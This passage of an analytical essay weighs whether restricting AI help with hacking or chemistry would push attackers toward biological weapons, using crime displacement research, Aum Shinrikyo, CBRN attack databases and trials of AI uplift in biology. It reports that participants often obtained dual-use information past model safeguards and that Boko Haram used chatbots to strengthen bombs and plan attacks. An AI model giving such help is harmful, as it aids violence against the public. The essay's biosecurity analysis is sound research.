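| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

The overall tie between displacement and diffusion, which people often cite as reassurance, comes almost entirely from the first row, where crime prevention in one street frequently helped the streets next to it. Without that row, displacement appeared in 28% of the checks and diffusion in 17%. Limits on an AI model have nothing comparable to neighbouring streets. The closest equivalent to a move from hacking to biology is a change in the type of offence. Displacement was also more common than diffusion in that category, although nearly three quarters of the checks found no displacement.

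The 26% is the fraction of checks that found any sign of displacement, however slight. It does not measure the diversion share, which is the fraction of prevented crimes that were replaced by others. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the displacement with the reduction in crime in only 13 studies, all of them about crime moving between places. Where displacement did occur in these studies, it was on average smaller than the reduction.

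The percentages also rest on uneven evidence. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many evaluations were too weakly designed to give a confident answer. Researchers can miss displacement if offenders move to another police district or take up a crime that victims rarely report, so the true rate of displacement could well be higher.

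Reviews of policing reach a similar conclusion about whether crime moves from one place to another. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits* that when police concentrate on a small area, the surrounding areas are more likely to benefit than to suffer. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

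#### Which offenders move, and where

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether offenders who are blocked from one crime turn to another depends mainly on motivation, familiarity and opportunity. Career criminals and people with a drug addiction are more likely to find another crime, while casual offenders tend to stop. Those who do move prefer places, targets and techniques they already know, and the less a new crime resembles the old one, the less likely they are to try it. Someone who steals for money usually looks for another way to get money.

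Criminals who are blocked from one crime don't always switch to a similar one. When banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, with no evidence of a shift to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no displacement to a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up. In both cases the offenders had other illegal ways to get money, but these were presumably riskier or required skills and contacts they didn't have. This fits the choice model, in which an attacker whose best option gets worse may prefer doing nothing to taking the next-best option.

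The Center also suggests that diffusion of benefits occurs because offenders often don't know exactly how far a new measure extends, so they overestimate the risk and avoid targets it doesn't protect.

### When British household gas became safer

The best-known argument against inevitable displacement comes from suicide prevention. British households used to cook and heat with gas that contained carbon monoxide, and many suicides involved it. During the 1960s and early 1970s, suppliers gradually switched to gas with less carbon monoxide. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides in most other European countries kept rising.

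If people had simply turned to other methods, total suicides would not have fallen like this. Clarke and Mayhew applied the lesson to crime, arguing that opportunity can determine whether people act at all, not only how. The timing supports the link with gas, since Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in both sexes and every age group as the gas's carbon monoxide content fell.

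Still, there may have been some displacement. Suicides by other methods generally increased over the same period, and Kreitman found a marked increase in some groups. But unemployment was also rising in the 1960s, and it might have increased these suicides even if the gas had never changed. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt, 1984) found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980. Two series that both drift upward will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other, so the correlation doesn't rule out displacement. Even if the whole increase was displacement, it was much smaller than the fall in gas suicides.

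The gas case shows that even an act that looks determined can depend heavily on which methods are within reach. But it is a poor guide to terrorists, because many suicides happen in a crisis that passes, while a group that plans an attack for months has time to look for another method. Terrorists are most like the people in the gas case who would have persisted, and we can't tell from the totals how many of them there were.

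### What carries over to AI

The airport and embassy studies give fairly good evidence that some attackers change methods when a defender blocks the one they prefer, but the new methods were similar to the old ones. A group that can hijack a plane already has guns, people willing to use them and a list of demands, and it can use all of these to seize a building or kidnap a businessman. Kidnapping also gives the group hostages, publicity and something to bargain with, as hijacking did. Bocchino quotes Enders as expecting terrorists to move to "other similar types of attacks".

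A hacker would have to learn biology almost from scratch, and an outbreak wouldn't bring in money or stolen data. Going by the historical cases, a hacker who runs into a limit on one AI model would most likely switch to another model, which requires no new skills, or to a form of fraud that requires less technical ability.

A move from chemical to biological weapons would be more like the historical cases, in both skills and aims, than a move from hacking to biological weapons. None of the studies above tested the move from chemical weapons, but their pattern suggests it is the more likely of the two.

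The effect of a security measure also depends on how widely it applies. Metal detectors went into airports around the world, and the gas became safer in every home, but a limit that one AI developer imposes covers only that developer's models. It therefore puts less pressure on attackers to change what they do, so both displacement and diffusion of benefits should be weaker. Diffusion could still occur if someone who is refused help with hacking assumes that the developer is watching for other dangerous requests too, and drops a different plan. Whether people react to AI refusals in this way is unknown.

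None of this evidence can rule out that attackers switched to biological weapons in a very small share of cases. Sandler's figure is 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, or 56 a year. If 0.2% of those had reappeared as biological attacks, there would have been about one attempt every nine years, or two between 1973 and 1988. Enders and Sandler looked for changes of several attacks per quarter in data that already fluctuated a great deal, so they would almost certainly have missed so few.

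## Why terrorists have seldom chosen biological weapons

The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before it killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Between 1990 and 1993 it released what it believed were deadly biological agents several times, apparently without making anyone ill. This is the best-documented case of a group switching between biological weapons and another kind, and the group switched away from biological weapons.

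### Aum Shinrikyo's decisions

Much of what outsiders know about the cult's choices comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former cult leaders. Bleek helped with the early stages of that work and draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should hasten it. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. They sprayed their product near US naval bases, an airport and the parliament building without the police noticing.

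That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled both its chemical and biological facilities. In 1992 it resumed biological work with anthrax, apparently on Asahara's whim, and in 1993 it released what it had made without hurting anyone. It went back to botulinum toxin the same year and failed again. It did succeed in making sarin, and killed people with it more than once.

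Only Aum's later reliance on sarin counts as displacement, because the difficulty of biological weapons caused it. The cult was already building chemical production facilities in 1990, before it could have known that its biological weapons work would keep failing. According to Bleek, it pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and "ultimately as a substitute".

Aum had far more money and staff than most violent groups, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but had little practical feel for working with bacteria. Danzig considered that gap important, and CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Bleek thinks Aum probably never had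 a harmful organism, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had. Asahara's explanation was that the Americans had exaggerated bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Aum's switch from biological to chemical weapons supports the idea that attackers who can't use one weapon move to a similar one. The group still wanted to kill many people by unconventional means, and it used the unconventional weapon its members could make. If something had blocked its chemical work, it might well have put more effort into biology, since it had already returned to biology twice after failures. But more effort would probably not have produced a working weapon. A limit on AI help with chemistry could therefore lead a group like this to attempt more biological attacks without causing many more deaths from them, as long as the group was no better at biology than Aum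 was.

The case is much weaker evidence about hackers. Aum's members also looked into earthquake machines and prospecting for uranium, so the group was drawn to exotic weapons before it made any practical comparison. The two biological agents the group seriously pursued don't normally spread from person to person, so even this programme was not a serious attempt to start an epidemic.

The 1990 arrests, part of a police investigation into a land deal, unintentionally shut down two weapons programmes. The biological programme stayed closed until 1992, so this was a temporary diffusion of benefits.

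### What attackers have used

Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023), in *Breaking taboos*, report that only 433 (0.24%) of the 181,691 terrorist incidents in a global database from 1970 to 2017 involved CBRN weapons. Few of those incidents involved biological weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a University of Maryland database of CBRN events since 1990 that includes plots as well as attacks. Of its 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 83.5% used a chemical agent and 28 (9.9%) used a biological one. Every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, which can't spread from person to person.

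Biological agents feature in 22.3% of the database's 593 events, or about 132. Only 28 of these reached an attempted attack, roughly one in five, compared with about half of the chemical plots. Some of this gap may come from people who considered both kinds of agent and then used chemicals, since 51 events involved both.

Binder also found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned. In at least 12 of these cases, they went on to plan a conventional attack. For example, a couple in Britain planned to use ricin, a toxin, and then turned to a bomb. These cases are unusually direct evidence of switching because they follow particular plotters instead of comparing annual totals. They also support the worry that stopping one kind of attack can lead to another, although here the plotters switched to a more familiar weapon. Binder raises the possibility that a government might prefer not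 to disrupt an unpromising CBRN plot if doing so would push the plotters toward a bomb.

Plotters have also switched from conventional to unconventional weapons. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney abandoned a chemical plan, tried and failed to place a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to planning a chemical attack, which the authorities stopped. So a failed conventional attack can lead people to an unconventional one, at least when they have considered one before. The database can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out people who planned only conventional attacks.

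### Studies of weapon choice

Most research on how terrorists choose weapons compares familiar ones. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017) used data on more than 350 terrorist organisations to examine when groups prefer guns to bombs. They argued that groups with few recruits tend to avoid guns, because a gun exposes the person who fires it to more danger, but that groups that want to maintain social order need them. The data showed that both goals and resources matter, except for militias and groups whose goals cross national borders.

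This fits the simple choice model, but the study explains a choice between two weapons that almost every group can get. The exception for groups with international goals is also a problem, because these groups include al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which have shown more interest in unconventional weapons than most.

*Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process* (Clark and Guarrieri, 2020) studied people who had already decided to pursue a CBRN weapon. Its model treats a plot as a series of stages, from planning through acquiring and preparing a weapon to an attempted attack. At each stage the plotters may advance, give up or be caught. The model takes the probabilities of these outcomes from 517 recorded events. To simulate one kind of perpetrator, such as a cult, it gives more weight to past events involving that kind. The results show correlations between the type of perpetrator,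 the weapon and the outcome.

The model is useful for studying where plots end, but two simplifications make it less useful for studying displacement. It assumes that plotters pursue one agent at a time, so it can't represent a group like Aum, which worked on two and came to rely on one. It also counts failure to produce a working weapon as abandonment. It therefore doesn't distinguish someone who lost interest from someone who tried hard and failed, although the second person seems much more likely to try something else.

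Asal and colleagues studied which of 140 insurgent groups pursued CBRN weapons between 1998 and 2012. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use such weapons. The researchers interpret these attacks as a sign that a group is willing to break taboos for shock value. If they are right, interest in CBRN weapons depends more on a group's general approach to violence than on whether it has lost some other option.

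Other studies disagree about who is most likely to be interested in these weapons. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, found that groups with allies were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons, but found no significant link with religious ideology. *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism*, which used a different database, found that Islamic ideology and acting alone were among the strongest predictors. According to Maryland Today, a study of individual extremists by Thomas Guarrieri found that single-issue extremists were more likely to pursue chemical or biological weapons than Islamists or the far right or left, and that education made no detectable difference. These studies cover different populations, which may explain some of the disagreement, but together they don't give a reliable profile of who might switch to biological weapons.

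START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit*, from the terrorism research centre behind the Maryland database, reports that the most lethal and best-connected groups, and those in wealthy countries, were the most likely to pursue CBRN weapons. But these traits did not necessarily make a group able to acquire them.

### Why biology is rare, and what a limit would change

Most violent groups do not want to kill strangers indiscriminately. An insurgent army has little use for a disease that would spread through the population it hopes to govern. At least 43% of the attacks in the Maryland database took place during an active insurgency, yet Binder found very little sign of serious biological work by insurgents. An AI system's refusal to help with hacking wouldn't make someone want mass death. People can become more extreme when they lose another way to get what they want,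 as Aum did after its humiliating election defeat, but a refused request is a much smaller setback.

Even fewer people have both the wish to use biological weapons and the skill to make them. Terrorists can be well educated without having that skill. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), recalls a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. The most common subject was engineering, which doesn't teach people to work with living organisms. Binder concludes that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and confined to criminals with inside access.

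Limiting AI's hacking ability doesn't remove this technical barrier, but some groups may be able to overcome it. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, point out that the Provisional IRA built its own mortars and that the Colombian rebel group FARC built submarines in the jungle. Groups can master difficult engineering if they have time, money and a safe place to work.

Biological materials are also hard to obtain. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared investigators could trace a purchase. According to Ackerman and Jacome, the difficulty of obtaining and keeping suitable organisms helps explain why most biological plots involve simple toxins such as ricin. Bergen lists ricin plots in Britain, Germany and India between 2003 and 2025, none of which led to an attack. Chlorine, by contrast, is widely available because people use it to treat water. Limits on an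 AI system don't change which materials a person can obtain. This matters most for limits on chemistry, because someone who is refused help with a nerve agent can still look for a common industrial chemical, which is a closer substitute than a pathogen.

Biological attacks are also slow and uncertain. Aum's first releases had so little effect that nobody outside the cult knew an attack had taken place, and the cult got no publicity. Limiting AI's hacking ability makes hacking slightly less attractive, but a person who wants fast results still has guns and bombs.

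Conventional weapons have usually killed more people than biological or chemical ones. Bergen compares Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group and shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, with Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who was one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. The FBI held Ivins responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, judges that even the Tokyo sarin attack probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer in charge of operations against the bombers told Bergen that only the explosions killed people.

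A limit on an AI capability could weaken this reason only by making familiar weapons unavailable, and no limit on AI removes guns or trucks. A limit on help with explosives might make bombs somewhat harder to build, but attackers would still have several options easier than biological weapons.

However, the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* suggests that unconventional weapons may appeal to groups because they are new and taboo, especially now that conventional mass-casualty attacks have become almost normal. That could increase interest in biological weapons over time, but the cause would be competition for attention, which exists whether or not developers restrict AI's hacking capabilities.

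### How much a short record can show

Bergen warns that AI and synthetic biology could help future attempts succeed. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The attacks of 11 September 2001 were also unlike any terrorism before them.

None of the 28 biological attacks in the Maryland database started an epidemic, but that record is too small to rule out a success rate of nearly 10%. If each attack had carried a 10% chance of starting an epidemic, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the attackers used toxins, which can't start an epidemic. Future attackers may also have better tools.

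Formal methods for estimating extreme events don't remove the difficulty. *Risk Analysis of Chemical, Biological, or Radionuclear Threats* used one to put the probability of an event with 5,000 casualties at between 0.1 and 0.3. But those casualties include injuries, and 5,510 people went to medical facilities after the Tokyo attack, most of them "worried well", as Ackerman and Jacome note. The estimate therefore applies to an event about as large as the Tokyo attack, counting everyone who sought care, and not to a pandemic.

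Experts have tended to overstate the threat. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years. In 2018, Ackerman and Jacome wrote that no non-state group had yet unequivocally carried out an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of when such an attack will happen, though it can't show that one never will.

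The diversion share depends on how many people choose biology, and the record is much better evidence for that than for how bad a successful attack would be. If about 0.24% of terrorist incidents involve CBRN weapons and about 10% of CBRN attacks are biological, then roughly one terrorist attack in 4,200 is biological. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different databases. The earlier worked example assumed that one violent attacker in a hundred chose biology, which now looks about forty times too high. If we correct that assumption and keep the example's other invented numbers, the share of stopped hacking attempts diverted to biology falls from 0.009% to about 0.0002%, or two biological attempts for every million hacking attempts stopped.

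The true figure could be several times higher. The Maryland database relies on public sources. In a talk that START reported, Binder noted that police discovered many known CBRN plots through chance encounters, which suggests that others went unnoticed. He also thinks some people who carried out conventional attacks may have first explored CBRN weapons undetected. Even if the figure were ten times higher, it would still be tiny for hackers. It could be much larger for people already interested in chemical weapons, whom the overall average hardly reflects.

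The historical rate also depends on biology staying difficult. Ackerman and Jacome describe most terrorists as conservative and imitative, which helps explain why so few have tried biological weapons. But they warn that one success, even a lucky one, could encourage others by proving that it can be done. Attackers who prefer bombs because nobody has made biological weapons work might then change their ranking. If they did, a limit on some other capability would push more people toward biological weapons than the past record suggests.

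## How much AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons

By the rough estimate reached above, a limit on AI help with hacking would lead to about two biological attempts for every million hacking attempts it stops. How much harm those attempts do depends on whether they work. If everyone who turns to biology fails as Aum Shinrikyo did, displacement adds attempts but almost no deaths. In symbols,

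added harm = N × s × p × H

where N is the number of hacking attempts the limit stops, s is the diversion share, p is the chance that a diverted attempt succeeds and H is the harm from a success. With s at two in a million and an invented p of 1 in 1,000, a limit would have to stop 500 million hacking attempts before it led to one successful biological attack. If AI raised p to 1 in 10, the figure would be 5 million.

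AI help with biology can also raise s, because people are more likely to choose an attack they expect to succeed. Uplift in biology therefore adds to the risk in two ways. Most of what researchers know about this uplift comes from two studies published in February 2026.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus, but with harmless materials and without joining the steps into one process. One group of 76 people could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models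 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people who had only the internet (6.6%). This one-person gap is not evidence that AI made things worse, and it is only weak evidence that AI failed to help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

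Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but it may have made no difference, and it probably didn't triple the chance of success. The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, well below the 2.9 that would result if the advantage multiplied from task to task.

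In the choice example with invented numbers, a biological attack had a 1% chance of success and a payoff of −40. Even at the top of the credible interval, AI would raise the chance to only 2.62% and the payoff to about −24, which is still worse than doing nothing.

There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn partial progress into success.

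The trial is an imperfect guide to what attackers could do. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants worked only four hours a day and could not ask another person for help. Five people succeeded with only the internet, so some people can do the work without AI. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, thinks nobody should dismiss this, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

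The models tested are also out of date. Participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released several stronger generations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Hindustan Times reported in November that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but no results appeared to be public by mid-November. No published randomised trial seems to have tested whether a 2026 model helps beginners in a laboratory.

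### Tests on a computer

The results are very different for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several AI models from the first half of 2025. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, a large effect of roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is a ratio of odds.

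One of the eight was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed with virologists. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. For each one, the person or model must select all the correct statements from a list. In the table below, the scores for models working alone come from *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), and from Hindustan Times. The other scores come from Zhang and colleagues.

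| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Beginners with internet only | 5.1% |
| Virologists with internet only | 22.2% |
| Beginners with AI | 27.7% |
| Best model alone when the test came out in 2025 | 43.8% |
| Newest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% |

The evidence that AI can help beginners perform like expert virologists has limitations. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had up to an hour and a half. Only ten beginners took the written tests. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. But they inferred this from participants' written comments, and some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

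Earlier studies found much less uplift, even on written tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. The think tank RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without AI and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The newer models are probably much more helpful, but these studies used different tasks, so the size of the change is uncertain.

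### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Righetti discusses the laboratory trial in a post for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, and notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Participants in the trial could use o3 but still mostly failed. This gap between test scores and laboratory results matters for displacement because the possible explanations differ on whether better models will soon close it.

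Tests of an AI model's virology knowledge only partly show how much it would help an attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the Virology Capabilities Test to evaluate a new AI model, and describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included all the relevant facts, but a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the reply makes sense.

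Beginners aren't good at getting help from AI models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than with a person using them. On a general molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while beginners with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

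Another common explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial said that YouTube helped them most, which fits this explanation, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a chatbot that can supply more biological information won't help beginners much.

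However, the models also frequently gave wrong advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND. Hong and colleagues had noticed the problem too, finding that people with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. The reanalysis reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same kind of work, so bad advice should become less of a barrier as models improve.

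The trial results give some support to the second explanation. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. They may be right about the skills, but few participants completed all three core tasks, and the trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. More accurate advice should help, but nobody yet knows by how much. The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million to researchers who will study how closely test scores track real laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*,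 2026).

AI can also increase people's confidence more than their ability. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI often rated their confidence close to 100%, but when they claimed complete certainty they scored about 45% on average. Such overconfidence could draw an attacker into biology, as in the earlier choice example, though it may not last once the attacker starts work. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

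### Who gains the most

Chan and colleagues argue that uplift depends heavily on what the user already knows and has. People with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Organised groups can divide the work and share equipment, so they can act on information that would be useless to someone working alone. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts and laboratories, but those same resources could make a small improvement matter more.

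Evidence on how much AI helps trained biologists is thin and mixed. Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests, experts with PhDs worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments with its models than with only the internet. But every plan contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas. Experts are better placed than beginners to catch such errors, but they evidently missed some in these tests.

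A limit on hacking would therefore not displace the users with the best chance of success. A trained biologist who wants to cause an epidemic has little reason to start with hacking. Such people are also rare. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks remain extremely uncommon. States employ their own hackers and are unlikely to abandon an operation because a chatbot refuses to help. Most people displaced from hacking would be beginners in biology, so they would probably be less likely to succeed than biological attackers in general.

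An organised group could be an exception. A group with both a hacker and a biologist might shift its money and time to the biologist's work if it lost AI help with hacking. A group like Aum, which had money and academic training but little practical skill, might benefit from AI help with troubleshooting more than almost anyone, but none of the published trials has studied a group like that.

### People who can code but know little biology

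The displacement claim mainly concerns attackers who know computers well but know little about biology. No published study seems to have tested whether AI helps such people in a laboratory.

The study that comes closest, by Zhang and colleagues, included 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program in Python and described themselves as beginners in biology. Each typically took on one long computer-based task. On a task that involved planning how to divide up a piece of DNA, participants with AI averaged 78% and those without it averaged 17%. Participants with AI also did better at programming a simulated laboratory robot. On a third coding task, everyone scored zero.

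AI made no significant difference to scores on a long virology problem, which averaged 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's help is in finding the right source, and people who are good at research may need that less.

These results suggest that a capable programmer with AI can do some of the digital work of biology. However, only about 15 people attempted each task, and none of them did any laboratory work. The laboratory trial doesn't show how well programmers with AI would do that work. About a third of its participants studied science or engineering subjects outside biology, but Hong and colleagues did not report those participants' results separately or test anyone's programming skills. They did check whether experience with AI models changed how much AI helped with growing cells,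 and found no clear sign that it did. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on "AI power users".

A hacker would probably get more out of AI than the average participant. Hackers are used to checking a tool's output, and many could run several models together or install specialised software. But a hacker can usually see within seconds that an attack on a computer has failed, and can try again with almost no effort or expense. It can take days to find out that a laboratory experiment has failed, and the result may give no clue about the cause. So a hacker's advantage would be largest in planning and smallest in the laboratory, where AI has also helped least.

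### When a limit on hacking leaves biological help intact

Developers usually restrict one subject at a time. A filter that blocks only help with attacking computer networks doesn't change how much the model helps with biology, so p in the formula stays the same.

Much of the relevant AI is in biological design tools rather than chatbots. These are specialised models that predict the shape of a protein, for example, or propose new genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes a project in which researchers used such models to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. Biological design tools cost far less to develop than the leading chatbots, and many are open to anyone. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries.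 Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, concludes that slowing down or safeguarding the leading chatbots would do less to prevent biological threats than cyber threats. That seems right for advanced design work but less relevant to the displaced hacker, because design tools give technical output that means little to an outsider. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in one well-known database and could not make much sense of the results. A beginner would need a general-purpose model to explain the tool and run it.

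### When limiting coding or agents would reduce biological risk

Two AI capabilities are complements if each makes the other more useful. Coding complements biology because much of modern biology involves data and software. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own and can operate other programs, also complement biology. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send biological questions to agents, which will choose the specialised tools, run them and explain the results in plain language. If he is right, removing agents would also remove much of beginners' access to those tools.

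There is already some evidence that agents can do this work. According to Chan and colleagues, every AI agent tested on three biological coding tasks outperformed the median human expert. In follow-up experiments, an OpenAI model wrote scripts that successfully directed a laboratory robot.

Automation could eventually replace some of the hands-on skill that beginners lack. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the materials and stepped in when equipment failed. The experiments also did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that a beginner could do anything dangerous with such a system. For now, limiting AI coding and agents would probably hinder trained people and organised groups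 more than a lone beginner, because they are the ones with equipment to automate.

Whether a limit lowers biological risk overall depends on two opposing effects. Suppose it raises the number of biological attempts by a fraction a and lowers each attempt's chance of success by a fraction b. The expected number of successful attacks is then multiplied by

(1 + a) × (1 − b)

In the worked example that took motives into account, removing hacking raised the number of biological attackers from 1 to 1.05. That increase would be canceled out if the chance of success fell by just under 5%. The limit on chemical help raised the number from 1 to about 5, so the chance of success would have to fall by 80% to cancel out the increase. A broad limit on coding and agents could plausibly offset the small displacement from hacking, but is very unlikely to offset displacement as large as that in the chemical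 example.

Most limits on hacking don't restrict coding in general. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra cover advanced cyber abilities, and customers can still use the model to write ordinary software, including software for biology. Delaying or withdrawing a model would reduce the help attackers get with coding, agents and biology, unless a rival model is nearly as good. But ordinary programmers and scientists would lose the same help, so developers are unlikely to restrict all coding just to make biological attacks a little harder.

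## What attackers who use AI do when a model refuses them

A limit on AI help with hacking can push an attacker toward biological weapons only if it stops them and they then change their plans. The evidence on how attackers react to refusals comes mainly from interviews with former militants and the records of one AI developer, Anthropic. In the documented cases, attackers usually kept the same plan and looked for another way to get the same help.

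### What attackers use AI for

The most detailed account of a terrorist group's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria and published her results on 10 July, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions used AI before, during and after attacks. Former members said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, make bombs more powerful, plan tactics and work out what had gone wrong in a battle. One former fighter recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had learned from AI that sending only 20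 sometimes made sense.

Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that when Nigerian forces dug trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle attacks, the militants asked a chatbot for help with the trenches. The group apparently used AI to keep its favourite method of attack working instead of switching to another.

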